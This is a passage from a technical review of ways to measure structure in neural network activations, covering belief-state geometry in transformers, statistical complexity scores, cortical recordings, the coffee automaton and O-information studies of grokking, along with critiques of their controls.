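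Once the observer has found the position, only three beliefs recur, one for each causal state. With other hidden Markov models, the observer never becomes certain of the hidden state, and there are infinitely many beliefs. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) points out that there is no closed formula for the statistical complexity of a general hidden Markov model, even when it has only a few hidden states and they are fully specified.

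### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on a process of this kind called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits the letter of the state it is in with a probability of 85%, so an observer who sees only the letters is never certain of the state. A belief about the state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal in that triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

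The transformer had four layers and saw ten letters at a time. Its *residual stream*, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output, had 64 entries at each position. The researchers ran all possible input sequences through the network, recorded the activations $a$ at the end of the residual stream, and calculated the belief $b$ that an ideal observer would hold after the same letters. They then fitted a linear regression,

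$$b \approx Wa + c,$$

choosing $W$ and $c$ to minimise the squared error. The fitted map picks out a flat, two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional space, and the activations in that slice closely reproduced the fractal. Nobody had given the network the hidden states or the triangle.

The same regression at earlier checkpoints showed the fractal emerging gradually. The regression error fell during training, and networks with a lower loss also had a lower regression error. This is good evidence that learning produces the geometry, but not that the geometry appears before performance improves.

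Two controls make it unlikely that the regression had forced the activations into the expected shape. When the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, pairing each input with the belief for some other input, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

The researchers used a second process to test whether the network kept information about more than the next digit. This process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations agreed well with distances between the corresponding belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but much less well with distances between next-digit forecasts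 ($R^2 = 0.31$).

In this second network, however, no single layer contained the full geometry, which appeared only when the researchers concatenated the activations of all layers. A structure measure computed from the last layer alone would have missed it. The regression can also miss structure altogether, because it finds only beliefs that the activations encode linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly.

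### Language models and interacting agents

Those networks were tiny, and their training data came entirely from the process under study. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same geometry in six openly available language models, without further training. They prompted the language models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear regression on the activations after that point recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

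The researchers also altered the activations, replacing the belief encoded at the last few positions with a different one. The model's predictions changed to those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than a regression because it suggests that the model uses the encoded information. However, the model may use only part of the belief. Every belief implies a forecast for the next letter, and Balcells and colleagues could not establish that anything beyond this forecast affects later predictions.

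In one control, they gave the models sequences in which each letter was independent of the others, or depended only on the one before, and used linear regression to try to recover the beliefs that the full process would have implied. The fit was still surprisingly good in three of the four families of processes. It was usually better for genuine sequences, by roughly the amount the theory predicted. The high $R^2$ values are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and most of the evidence lies in the difference from the controls.

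*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data that comes from several separate parts. The number of dimensions needed to represent a joint belief about all the parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, while the number needed for a separate belief about each part grows only linearly. Transformers trained on independent parts learned separate beliefs, each in its own subspace of the residual stream. Early in training, they also tended to represent the parts separately when the parts were not independent, even though this made predictions worse. Some of the structure in activations early in training may therefore reflect what is easy for transformers to represent more than what is in the data.

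*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that react to each other. The agents are small random machines with hidden states, and each one's output is the other's input. A four-layer transformer learned to predict their joint behaviour. By step 50,000, linear regression recovered the beliefs about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, and when the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct new values.

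When the researchers swapped the roles of the two agents, the $R^2$ was at least 0.83 before training, probably because much of the belief can be predicted from the latest symbol and its position. Training raised it to at least 0.998, reducing the unexplained share of the variance from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%. As with Heap and colleagues' random language models, only the measurement at step 0 shows that an $R^2$ of 0.83 is not evidence of learning.

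Ehrlich and colleagues also tested the effect of hiding information by training some networks on the actions of both agents and others on the actions of only one. An ideal predictor needs 8 dimensions for its beliefs when both agents are visible and about 22 when one is hidden, because it can no longer represent the two agents separately. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained networks' activations also rose, from an average of 16 with both agents visible to 27 with one hidden. This coarse-graining made the process more complex by discarding the detail that had kept it simple, although coarse-graining is supposed to simplify a description by removing noise.

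### Scoring a network when the answer is unknown

All of these regressions need the correct beliefs as their target. They work well for showing that a network has learned a structure the researcher already knows. When a task has no known solution, there are no values of $b$ to fit in $b \approx Wa + c$. A structure score for a network trained on such a task has to come from the activations alone, and success with known processes does not show that this is possible. Ehrlich and colleagues call finding beliefs without a known answer the pivotal next step towards studying ordinary language models.

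The direct approach would be to estimate the causal states, or at least the excess entropy, by counting how often each block of symbols occurs. Let $H(L)$ be the entropy of blocks of length $L$. The apparent entropy rate at that length is $h(L) = H(L) - H(L-1)$, and Crutchfield and Feldman show that excess entropy is the sum of all the overestimates:

$$E = \sum_{L=1}^{\infty}\left[h(L) - h_\mu\right].$$

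The process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit has a true entropy rate of one-third of a bit per digit, since one digit in three is random.

| Block length | Apparent entropy rate (bits) | Overestimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0 |

The overestimates add up to 1.585 bits, or $\log_2 3$, the amount needed to store one of three positions. But to an observer who counts only single digits, the sequence looks like fair coin flips. Crutchfield and Feldman argue more generally that any regularity an observer misses appears as randomness, so too little data makes a structured process look noisy.

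With two symbols and a short cycle, blocks of four are enough. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible blocks of four. Activations are even harder to count because they are continuous and must first be converted into symbols. Even if each of 64 units is recorded only as on or off, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns at a single moment. No one can collect enough data to count these, so in practice researchers have to make separate estimates for small pieces of the network.

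### A warning from random Boolean networks

In 2004, Cosma Shalizi and colleagues proposed a local version of statistical complexity for cellular automata. A cell's local past consists of the recent states of the cells that could have influenced it. The method groups local pasts that imply the same local future, and the score is the entropy of these groups. Every cell in a cellular automaton follows the same rule, so it makes sense to pool the data from all cells at one moment.

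Gong and Socolar (2012), in *Quantifying the complexity of random Boolean networks*, tried this on networks whose nodes differ. Each node is on or off, takes input from two randomly chosen nodes, and has its own logical rule, such as "on if both inputs are on". Depending on the mix of rules, the network is either in an ordered regime, where small disturbances die out and nearly all nodes settle at a fixed value, or in a disordered regime, where disturbances spread. The *sensitivity*, which is the average number of nodes that change at the next step if one node flips, is below 1 in the ordered regime and above 1 in the disordered regime. In these networks it cannot exceed 2.

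The pooled score could be high even when almost every node was frozen. In one network with a sensitivity of exactly 1, half the nodes were on and half were off, and Gong and Socolar's formula gives 1.5 bits, its maximum. Almost all of these nodes were frozen, but at different values, and pooling made these fixed differences look like complexity.

Gong and Socolar then calculated a score for each node from its own behaviour over time and averaged the scores. A frozen node now scored zero, and so did a node whose past did not help predict its future. The average was close to zero for sensitivities up to 1 and again at the maximum of 2. In one family of networks it peaked at about 0.29 bits, at a sensitivity near 1.5. The scores of individual nodes also correlated (at 0.4 to 0.7) with how much the rest of the network changed when a random number generator replaced the node.

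Neurons also differ from one another because each has its own weights. Even before training, some are active on nearly every input and others on almost none. A score that pools neurons would count these differences as structure, even in a network whose activations did not respond to the input. Training can widen the differences, for example by silencing some neurons, which could raise the pooled score without any new computation. Scoring each neuron across many inputs and then averaging avoids this error, but it leaves out synergy, the information available only from several neurons together.

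## Computing a score from activations, step by step

Some two-sided measures require neither causal states nor a known answer. They compute a single number from a histogram, which counts how often each outcome occurred. This calculation takes seconds, but building the histogram from a network's activations requires several decisions, each of which can change the result.

### From a network to a histogram

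1. Choose a *probe set*, the inputs on which to record activations, and keep it the same at every checkpoint. Otherwise the score can move although the network has not changed. For addition modulo 113, the probe set can be all 12,769 pairs. A language model needs a sample of text, and news articles may give a different score from computer code. It helps to score training inputs and held-out inputs separately, because a network that has memorised its training data may respond differently to the two.
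2. Choose a layer and, in a transformer, a token position. One layer may not be enough, since Shai and colleagues found a network in which no single layer contained the full belief geometry. Pooling all positions mixes the start of a text, where the model has little to go on, with later positions where it has plenty of context.
3. Normalise the activations. They often grow or shrink during training, and with fixed bins, growth alone spreads them over more bins and raises the entropy. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation prevents this, but it also magnifies the tiny fluctuations of a nearly silent neuron until they count as much as those of an active one.
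4. Discretise the activations by assigning each value, or each group of values, to one of a limited number of outcomes.
5. Coarse-grain by merging outcomes that differ only in ways that count as noise. Any structure that the merging removes is invisible to the score.
6. Count the outcomes and compute the score.
7. Repeat with the same settings at every checkpoint, for several training runs with different random seeds. A bump in a single run may be chance.

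### Bins, on/off patterns and ordinal patterns

The most direct way to discretise activations is to divide their range into bins. Using only four bins loses fine detail, but with 100,000 bins and 1,000 activations, almost every activation falls in its own bin, and the entropy is close to $\log_2 1000$, about 10 bits, for almost any neuron whose output varies. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations based on Partial Information* (2022) deals with this by using networks with only four or eight quantisation levels per neuron.

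Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU neuron is "off" when it outputs zero and "on" otherwise, so on/off coding needs no choice of bin edges. A researcher can also record the joint pattern of several neurons, such as 0110, to preserve which neurons are on together. The number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron.

*Ordinal patterns*, which Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe introduced in 2002, record only the rank order of successive values. *Statistical complexity is maximized close to criticality in cortical dynamics* (Lotfi, Feliciano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with the series 4, 9, 6, 3, 5, 8, 2, 9, 6, which contains seven overlapping triples. The first, 4-9-6, has the order lowest, highest, middle, and the second, 9-6-3, falls throughout. Three values have six possible orders. In this series, lowest-highest-middle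 occurs twice and the other five occur once each, so the entropy is 98% of its maximum.

Ordinal patterns do not depend on the size of the values, so normalisation is unnecessary and outliers are harmless. But the values must have a meaningful order, such as the order of tokens in a text. Unrelated images have no such order, and rearranging them would change the score. The order can also come from training time. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) estimates complexity from the time order of a quantity logged during training. In an image classifier, freezing layers and pruning half the weights each lowered the estimate for the weight norm, so the cause of a drop cannot be identified from the estimate alone.

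### Entropy multiplied by distance from uniform

López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet (2010), in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, take a perfect crystal and an ideal gas as their two examples of simple systems. A crystal is almost always in one state, so its entropy is close to zero. A gas is equally likely to be in any of its states, so its entropy is at the maximum. Distance from the uniform distribution behaves the opposite way, large for the crystal and zero for the gas. The product of the two is small in both cases. For $N$ outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, LMC complexity is

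$$C = H \cdot D,\qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad D = \sum_i\left(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2.$$

Suppose half of a neuron's activations fall into the first of four bins, a quarter into the second and an eighth into each of the other two. The entropy is 1.75 bits out of a possible 2, so $H = 0.875$. The deviations from 1/4 are 0.25, 0, −0.125 and −0.125, and their squares add up to 0.094. The score is 0.875 × 0.094, or about 0.082.

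A later version replaces $D$ with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This takes the average of the distribution $P$ and the uniform distribution $U$, and measures how far the entropy $S$ of that average exceeds the average of their two entropies:

$$C_{JS} = H\cdot Q_0\left(S\!\left[\tfrac{P+U}{2}\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}S[P] - \tfrac{1}{2}S[U]\right).$$

The constant $Q_0$ scales the divergence so that its largest possible value is 1. Papers on brain recordings usually call this score statistical complexity, although it is unrelated to causal states.

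| Share of samples in each bin | $H$ | $D$ | LMC | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.284 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.094 | 0.082 | 0.098 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.678 | 0.27 | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With more than two outcomes, distributions of equal entropy can have different scores. Researchers therefore plot the score against $H$ on the *complexity–entropy plane*. López-Ruiz and colleagues derived the plane's boundaries for LMC. At a given entropy, the score is highest when one outcome is common and all others are equally rare. With four bins and $H = 0.5$, the score can lie anywhere from 0.125 to about 0.21. Near $H = 1$, $D$ is roughly proportional to $1 - H$, so the score adds little information beyond $H$. The Python package *ordpy* (2021) computes the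 plane from ordinal patterns in series and two-dimensional arrays.

Both formulas use only the counts. Randomly shuffling all of a layer's activations among neurons and inputs would leave the histogram and every score in the table unchanged, but a network that had to continue from the shuffled activations could only guess. The score therefore reflects the shape of the histogram, not how neurons relate to each other or to the input.

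Joint on/off patterns are a partial exception. Shuffling the order of the inputs still doesn't change them, but shuffling each neuron's values separately changes which neurons are on together, and so usually changes the score.

### Criticism, and an alternative from 2026

Feldman and Crutchfield tested LMC complexity on $L$ independent coins, each with probability $p$ of landing heads. With entropy in bits and no normalisation, they obtained

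$$C = L\,H(p)\left[(1-2p+2p^2)^L - 2^{-L}\right],$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of one coin. If $p = 0.1$, which could stand for neurons that are on for a tenth of inputs, one coin scores 0.15, three score 0.60, six score 0.81 and fifty score 0.001. Feldman and Crutchfield argue that independent coins should score zero, because there is no relation between them. Failing that, six coins should at least score twice as much as three.

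Feldman and Crutchfield also proved that the score shrinks to zero for long sequences from a large class of processes with finite memory, including the golden mean process, which has structure. *Tendency to Maximum Complexity in a Non-Equilibrium Isolated System* still uses the measure but acknowledges that it behaves badly as systems grow. It also notes that Feldman and Crutchfield's fix, which uses a different distance from the uniform distribution, yields only a function of the entropy. Activation scores from layers of different widths are therefore hard to compare.

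Feldman and Crutchfield also cite the finding that, as the number of outcomes grows, the highest-scoring distribution gives one outcome probability 2/3 and divides the rest equally among the others. A layer that was completely off for two-thirds of inputs and random for the remaining third would therefore get nearly the maximum score, though it is hard to see what structure that would represent.

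In August 2026, Mendes, Picoli and Curado (2026), in *Statistical complexity from fluctuations in the information content*, proposed a different score. The information content, or surprise, of an outcome is $\log_2 1/p_i$. Entropy is its average, and the new score is its variance:

$$V = \sum_i p_i\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^2 - S^2.$$

The distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 1.66, and the uniform distribution scores 0. The distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) also scores 0, because the two outcomes that occur are equally surprising, although it has the highest Jensen–Shannon score in the table.

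The main argument for the variance comes from physics, where it is proportional to the heat capacity of a system in thermal equilibrium. The two-dimensional Ising model is a grid of magnetic spins that lose their common alignment at a critical temperature. The variance peaks exactly at that temperature, while LMC complexity peaks slightly to one side of it. Mendes and colleagues also tested the logistic map, an equation that produces regular cycles or chaos depending on one parameter. Where chaos gives way to a cycle of three values, the variance dropped sharply and the older scores rose. The drop makes sense because the three values occur equally often and are therefore equally surprising.

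The variance also adds up across independent systems, so six coins do score twice as much as three. But one coin with $p = 0.1$ scores 0.90 and fifty such coins score 45, so Feldman and Crutchfield's main objection, that independent coins have no structure, is stronger here than before. Scoring activations involves both high-dimensional systems and coarse-graining, and how the variance behaves in either case is still an open question.

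### Recordings from the cortex

Neuroscientists have taken this approach further than anyone has with artificial networks. Lotfi and colleagues recorded 130 to 330 neurons in the visual cortex of each of seven anaesthetised rats for three hours. The cortex drifted between a synchronised state, in which neurons fire and fall silent together, and a desynchronised state, in which they fire irregularly. The researchers summed all neurons' spikes in short time bins and cut the recording into ten-second windows. They then converted each window into ordinal patterns and computed its Jensen–Shannon score.

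In one rat, a highly synchronised window had $H = 0.24$ and a score of 0.19, an intermediate one had $H = 0.60$ and a score of 0.30, and a desynchronised one had $H = 0.92$ and a score of 0.21. Entropy rose steadily from the synchronised state to the desynchronised state, while the score peaked between them, at an average of 0.333 across the rats.

Mendes and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon score cannot exceed a constant times $H(1-H)$, so it must be small when $H$ is near 0 or 1, and a peak somewhere in between was expected. The position of the peak is better evidence. Lotfi and colleagues measured synchrony by the coefficient of variation of the firing rate, its standard deviation divided by its mean, and the score peaked at 1.35 ± 0.15. Earlier studies with different methods had put the critical point between the two states at 1.4 ± 0.2 and 1.28 ± 0.08. In a simulated network of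 100,000 units with a known critical point, the peak was also close to that point. When the researchers shuffled the intervals between each neuron's spikes, the scores fell and entropy rose to its maximum. The preprint claims robustness to other window and bin lengths but has placeholders where the tested ranges should be.

de Paula, Jungmann and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing stimulus-dependent dynamics through statistical complexity*, applied the same score to recordings from several regions of the mouse brain. In the visual cortex, the median score was 0.16 to 0.26 while the mice looked at natural images and about 0.1 during spontaneous activity. In most midbrain areas it stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 throughout.

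The pattern length and window size make these scores harder to interpret. The researchers used patterns of six values, which have 720 possible orders, and windows of 2,000 values, so each pattern occurs fewer than three times on average and chance alone makes the counts uneven. Two thousand independent draws from 720 equally likely patterns would score about 0.08 instead of zero (overlap between neighbouring patterns changes this slightly). The low-complexity examples in the paper score 0.08 or 0.09, which is about the lowest this method can give, and the midbrain's score is barely higher.

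De Paula and colleagues created the natural-image condition by cutting out the quarter-second image presentations and joining them together. Each presentation lasts five time bins and a pattern covers six, so every pattern spans at least one join. The response to each new image then recurs every five bins, which may account for part of the higher score. Shuffling the spike intervals removes this rhythm along with the other temporal structure, so that control can't show whether the rhythm contributed to the score.

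### Apparent complexity and the coffee automaton

*Apparent complexity* is a different kind of two-sided score. For an object $x$ it is $H(f(x))$, where $f$ is a smoothing function that removes incidental detail. Aaronson and colleagues used the size of a compressed file to estimate $H$. They chose this score because they knew of no efficient way to approximate sophistication or logical depth.

They tested it on a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the *interacting* model, each step swaps one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. In the *non-interacting* model, every cream particle wanders at random, regardless of the others, and several can occupy the same cell. To score a state, the researchers did the following:

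1. They replaced each cell with the average of the small square of cells around it.
2. They rounded the averages to three levels: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream.
3. They compressed the rounded grid with gzip and took the file size as the apparent complexity. The compressed size of the original grid served as the entropy.

In both models, entropy rose while apparent complexity rose and then fell, as predicted. The maximum apparent complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid.

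For the non-interacting model, this contradicted a proof in the same paper. The expected amount of cream in each row follows from the grid size and the elapsed time, and with large enough squares the actual amount is almost always close to it. A description of the smoothed picture therefore needs little more than those two numbers. The extra complexity came from rounding. Where the cream thins out gradually, some row has an average close to the boundary between two levels. Tiny random fluctuations put some of that row's cells in one level and some in the other, and the resulting speckle makes the gzip file larger.

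To remove these *border pixels*, the researchers switched to seven levels and set any cell within one level of its row's most common value to that value. The bump flattened out in the non-interacting model but remained in the interacting one. They took this as evidence that the interacting model really becomes complex.

A few days after the paper appeared online in 2014, Brent Werness, a postdoctoral researcher in probability theory, discovered that apparent complexity stays low in the interacting model too. This is implied by a 2009 result by Liggett on the symmetric exclusion process, the mathematicians' name for particles that swap places in this way. Aaronson and colleagues concluded that the remaining bump was probably due to border pixels that their correction had missed.

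They stood by the definition and the general idea that complexity rises and falls, but withdrew the automaton as an example. Particles that only wander and bump into each other never form the tendrils that make real coffee and cream look complex. Aaronson suggested simulating a tendril directly, with a tip that moves at random and leaves a trail of cream. A reader of the announcement proposed the Ising model near its critical temperature, and Aaronson agreed that its apparent complexity is almost certainly large.

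The artefact was convincing because the speckle alone produces the rise and fall that everyone expected. At first there is one sharp border between cream and coffee. Midway, a gentle slope crosses several rounding boundaries, and many cells have values close to a boundary, so the speckle increases. At the end, the mixture is even and the slope has gone, so the speckle decreases.

Binning can create a peak in entropy and compressed size even when activations only drift steadily. Suppose training slowly moves a neuron's typical output from one bin into the next. Halfway through, half of the values are on each side of the edge, so both measures peak. To check for this, researchers can shift the bin edges and change the number of bins, and if the peak moves with the edges, it is an artefact.

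*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) includes a check of this kind. It links neurons whose activity is correlated above a threshold. The web of linked neurons formed within about 10 training iterations, became extensive by about 100, and had shrunk and become more compact by 200,000. It grew and shrank in the same way at thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the threshold.

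Smoothing is harder to justify across neurons in a fully connected layer than across cells in a cup of coffee. Neighbouring cells are physically close, but the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Renumbering the neurons and rearranging the weights to match would not change the network's behaviour, but the smoothed activations would compress to a different size. Smoothing makes more sense along positions in an image or a text, or across inputs that require the same answer. Another option is to use the loss to determine which detail is noise, as researchers have done with weights.

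### Scores over the course of training

Of the measures already tested on artificial networks, entropies of on/off patterns are the most similar to these scores. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, measured a layer's complexity by the entropy of its neurons' joint on/off pattern. A neuron that is always on or always off adds nothing to this entropy because its state never changes. In an image classifier with 56 layers, the entropy of the last block of layers rose during training and was higher for more difficult sets of images. The neurons were on about half the time in every case, so the differences in entropy came from neurons switching more independently of one another.

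Neurons that switched on and off like independent fair coins would have the maximum entropy, so high entropy doesn't show that activations are structured. In the experiment with random labels, the images had arbitrary categories, so a network could only memorise the list. Three of the five networks succeeded, and they had some of the highest entropies of all, while the two that failed had the lowest. High entropy indicated that a network was making many distinctions between inputs, whether or not these followed a rule.

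One result does resemble a signal of sudden learning. In an 11-layer highway network, a small network of a different design, the entropy dipped around epoch 7, at about the same time as test loss and accuracy changed abruptly. The dip did not occur in the 56-layer network.

Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021), in *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training of Feed-Forward ReLU*, measured pattern entropy over entire training runs. Entropy was high before training, ranging from about half the possible maximum in early layers to nearly the maximum in the last ones. It stayed high in networks with skip connections, which let information bypass layers, but in networks without them it dropped within the first few dozen steps and then slowly recovered. Lowering the learning rate, the size of each training step, briefly raised entropy in the last layer of most networks,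 so a jump in the score can come from the training schedule.

Hartmann and colleagues also explain why such entropies can saturate. A layer of $d$ neurons has at most $d$ bits of pattern entropy, but $n$ recorded patterns cannot yield more than $\log_2 n$ bits. With 1,000 inputs and 64 neurons, the limit is about 10 bits. A layer that produces a different pattern for every input reaches this limit, so its score depends only on the number of inputs.

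*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) found that pattern entropy fell as accuracy rose on most of its datasets, the opposite of Janik and Witaszczyk's result. Together, these studies report a rise, a fall, and a drop followed by a recovery, so the direction of change depends on the architecture and on how researchers count patterns.

No published study seems to have tracked the LMC, Jensen–Shannon or apparent complexity of a network's activations across training checkpoints. The nearest match is a company blog post about weights, *Exploring the Learning Secrets of Neural Networks Using Entropy and Complexity* (Jiménez, 2025). Jiménez trained a small classifier on images of digits and of clothing, and computed the Jensen–Shannon complexity of each layer's weight histogram at ten points in training. Entropy fell and complexity rose, which Jiménez interprets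 as the network organising itself.

A simpler explanation for the rise in score is that the weights started out uniformly distributed, which gives maximum entropy and a score of zero by definition, so almost any change would have raised it. Shuffling a trained layer's weights would ruin the classifier but leave the layer's score unchanged.

### Controls

A study of activations across checkpoints would need several comparisons before a rise or a peak could count as evidence of structure.

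| Control | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each neuron's activations across inputs | Each neuron's histogram | Whether the score reflects relations between neurons |
| Run the probe set through untrained networks | The inputs and the architecture | How much of the score was there before learning |
| Train on random labels | The inputs and the training method | Whether memorising is enough to raise the score |
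| Match the marginals, for example by setting bin edges so that every neuron fills its bins equally | Relations between neurons | Whether the change comes only from silenced or rescaled neurons |
| Recompute with half the probe set | The network and all other settings | Whether the score depends on the number of samples |

The last control matters because small samples distort both factors of the product. They lower the estimated entropy and raise the estimated distance from uniform, so noise gets a positive score. Using the same number of samples at every checkpoint reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the distortion also depends on how many distinct outcomes occur, which training can change.

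Estimates can agree across seeds and still be inaccurate. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) examined small neural networks trained to estimate *mutual information*, the number of bits that two variables share. One of their earlier results had shrunk from −0.107 to −0.017 when they repeated it with the same code, data and seeds. They then created artificial data with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions and a signal of known strength. Three types of estimator gave stable results across seeds and ranked stronger signals above weaker ones, but all missed a substantial part of the signal. An estimator given the signal's direction in advance recovered 98.7% and 93.3% of it, so the data did contain the information that the others missed.

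Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend testing an estimator on a planted signal with the same number of dimensions and samples as the real data. For a structure score, a network trained on a process such as Mess3 could provide that signal. A useful score should change as the belief states form.

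## Measuring how neurons share and combine information

Suppose three neurons are each on for half of a network's inputs. Each has the same histogram as a fair coin, with an entropy of 1 bit, no matter how the three are related. They could all switch on and off together, or switch independently. The third could also be on exactly when one of the first two is on and the other is off, a relation called *exclusive-or*. In that case, any two of the neurons are independent, and the relation can be detected only by looking at all three together.

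The exclusive-or neurons show synergy, and the identical ones show *redundancy*, which is information that several neurons each carry. Single-neuron histograms are the same in all three cases. Comparing pairs of neurons reveals the identical ones but can't distinguish exclusive-or neurons from independent ones.

Even measuring neurons in pairs can reveal more than measuring them one at a time. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) examined language models that predict a person's occupation from a biography. The models could use gender as a shortcut, and some training sets made this easier than others. Single-neuron entropy was lowest in the model with the most biased training data but showed no consistent order among the rest. Mutual information between pairs of neurons did separate the models, and was higher in those that relied more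 on gender, as measured by how easily a classifier could read gender from their activations.

### O-information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy. For $n$ variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, together called $X$, the *O-information* is

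$$\Omega(X) = (n-2)\,H(X) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\right],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $X_j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For any two variables it is always zero.

| Three bits | Entropy of all three | Entropy of one | Entropy of the other two | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1 |
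| Exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 |
| Independent | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 + 3 × (1 − 2) = 0 |

Neurons that never change also score zero, so the measure is zero for both complete order and pure noise. It avoids the fault that Feldman and Crutchfield found in LMC complexity, because any number of independent coin flips scores exactly zero.

A score of zero can also mean that synergy and redundancy cancel. For example, combining the three identical bits and the three exclusive-or bits into one system of six gives +1 − 1 = 0. *Total correlation*, the sum of the individual entropies minus the joint entropy, distinguishes this system from six independent coins, which also score zero. It is 6 − 3 = 3 bits for the combined system and 0 for the coins. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, therefore recommend reporting a measure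 of total strength alongside the balance.

### An early peak in synergy before grokking

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tracked O-information in networks that learn addition modulo 97. Each network had one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons and trained on 40% of the table, about 3,760 pairs. The researchers used five random seeds per setting. They scored the hidden layer as follows:

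1. They sorted the 250 neurons into 10 clusters of similar neurons, so that each input gave 10 numbers instead of 250.
2. They computed the O-information of every subset of 2 to 10 clusters. There are 1,013 such subsets, including 45 pairs that must score zero.
3. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.
4. For the plots, they reversed the sign of the synergy and rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1.

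With a low weight decay of 0.1, they identified five phases.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | – |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Loss has a second, small peak |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | – |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Accuracy rises |

Clauw and colleagues think that the network first learns simple features separately and then starts to combine them. With little weight decay, the network overfits when it first combines them and reaches a general solution only the second time. During decoupling, the network drops unnecessary combinations. With a weight decay of 2, the emergence phase led directly to decoupling, synergy peaked higher, and the network generalised sooner and more abruptly. A network with no weight decay but initial weights eight times the usual size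 also skipped the divergence phase.

Clauw and colleagues also report that a small, early peak in synergy can predict whether a network will grok. They tested seven settings, four with different values of weight decay and three with different scales for the initial weights. The peak appeared only in the three settings that led to grokking. They say the prediction still needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests.

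The failed networks make a poor comparison. Two of them had weight decays of 10 and 50, with a learning rate of 0.03. The standard version of AdamW, the training method, multiplies every weight at each step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. With a weight decay of 10, weights shrink by 30% per step. With 50, the factor is −0.5, so every weight halves and changes sign. Such a network can hardly retain anything, and its low synergy probably means that it never learned even the training data, which would also be visible in the training loss. A useful predictor would have to tell which of the networks that memorise the training data will later generalise.

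The method has further weaknesses:

- The estimator reshapes each cluster's values to fit a bell curve and then uses a formula for the entropy of such distributions. That formula depends only on correlations between pairs of clusters. Three clusters linked by exclusive-or would have no pairwise correlations and would score zero, so the method cannot detect the clearest case of synergy. It can detect weaker kinds, such as one cluster that is roughly the sum of two others.
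- Putting similar neurons in the same cluster hides the redundancy among them. The measured redundancy is only what remains between clusters, and a change in either score could come from a change in the clustering.
- After rescaling, the plots no longer show whether the lowest O-information was below zero, so a reader can't tell whether synergy ever dominated. The lowest of about a thousand noisy estimates also tends to look synergistic by chance.

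To test whether the synergistic neurons cause generalisation, Clauw and colleagues selected those found during the emergence phase, set all others to zero and trained the resulting smaller network. With a weight decay of 2, it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. But they acknowledge that the contrast between these neurons and the remaining ones was "not that large" in the networks with a clear emergence phase. If the remaining neurons can also learn the task, the experiment is weak evidence about which neurons the original network used.

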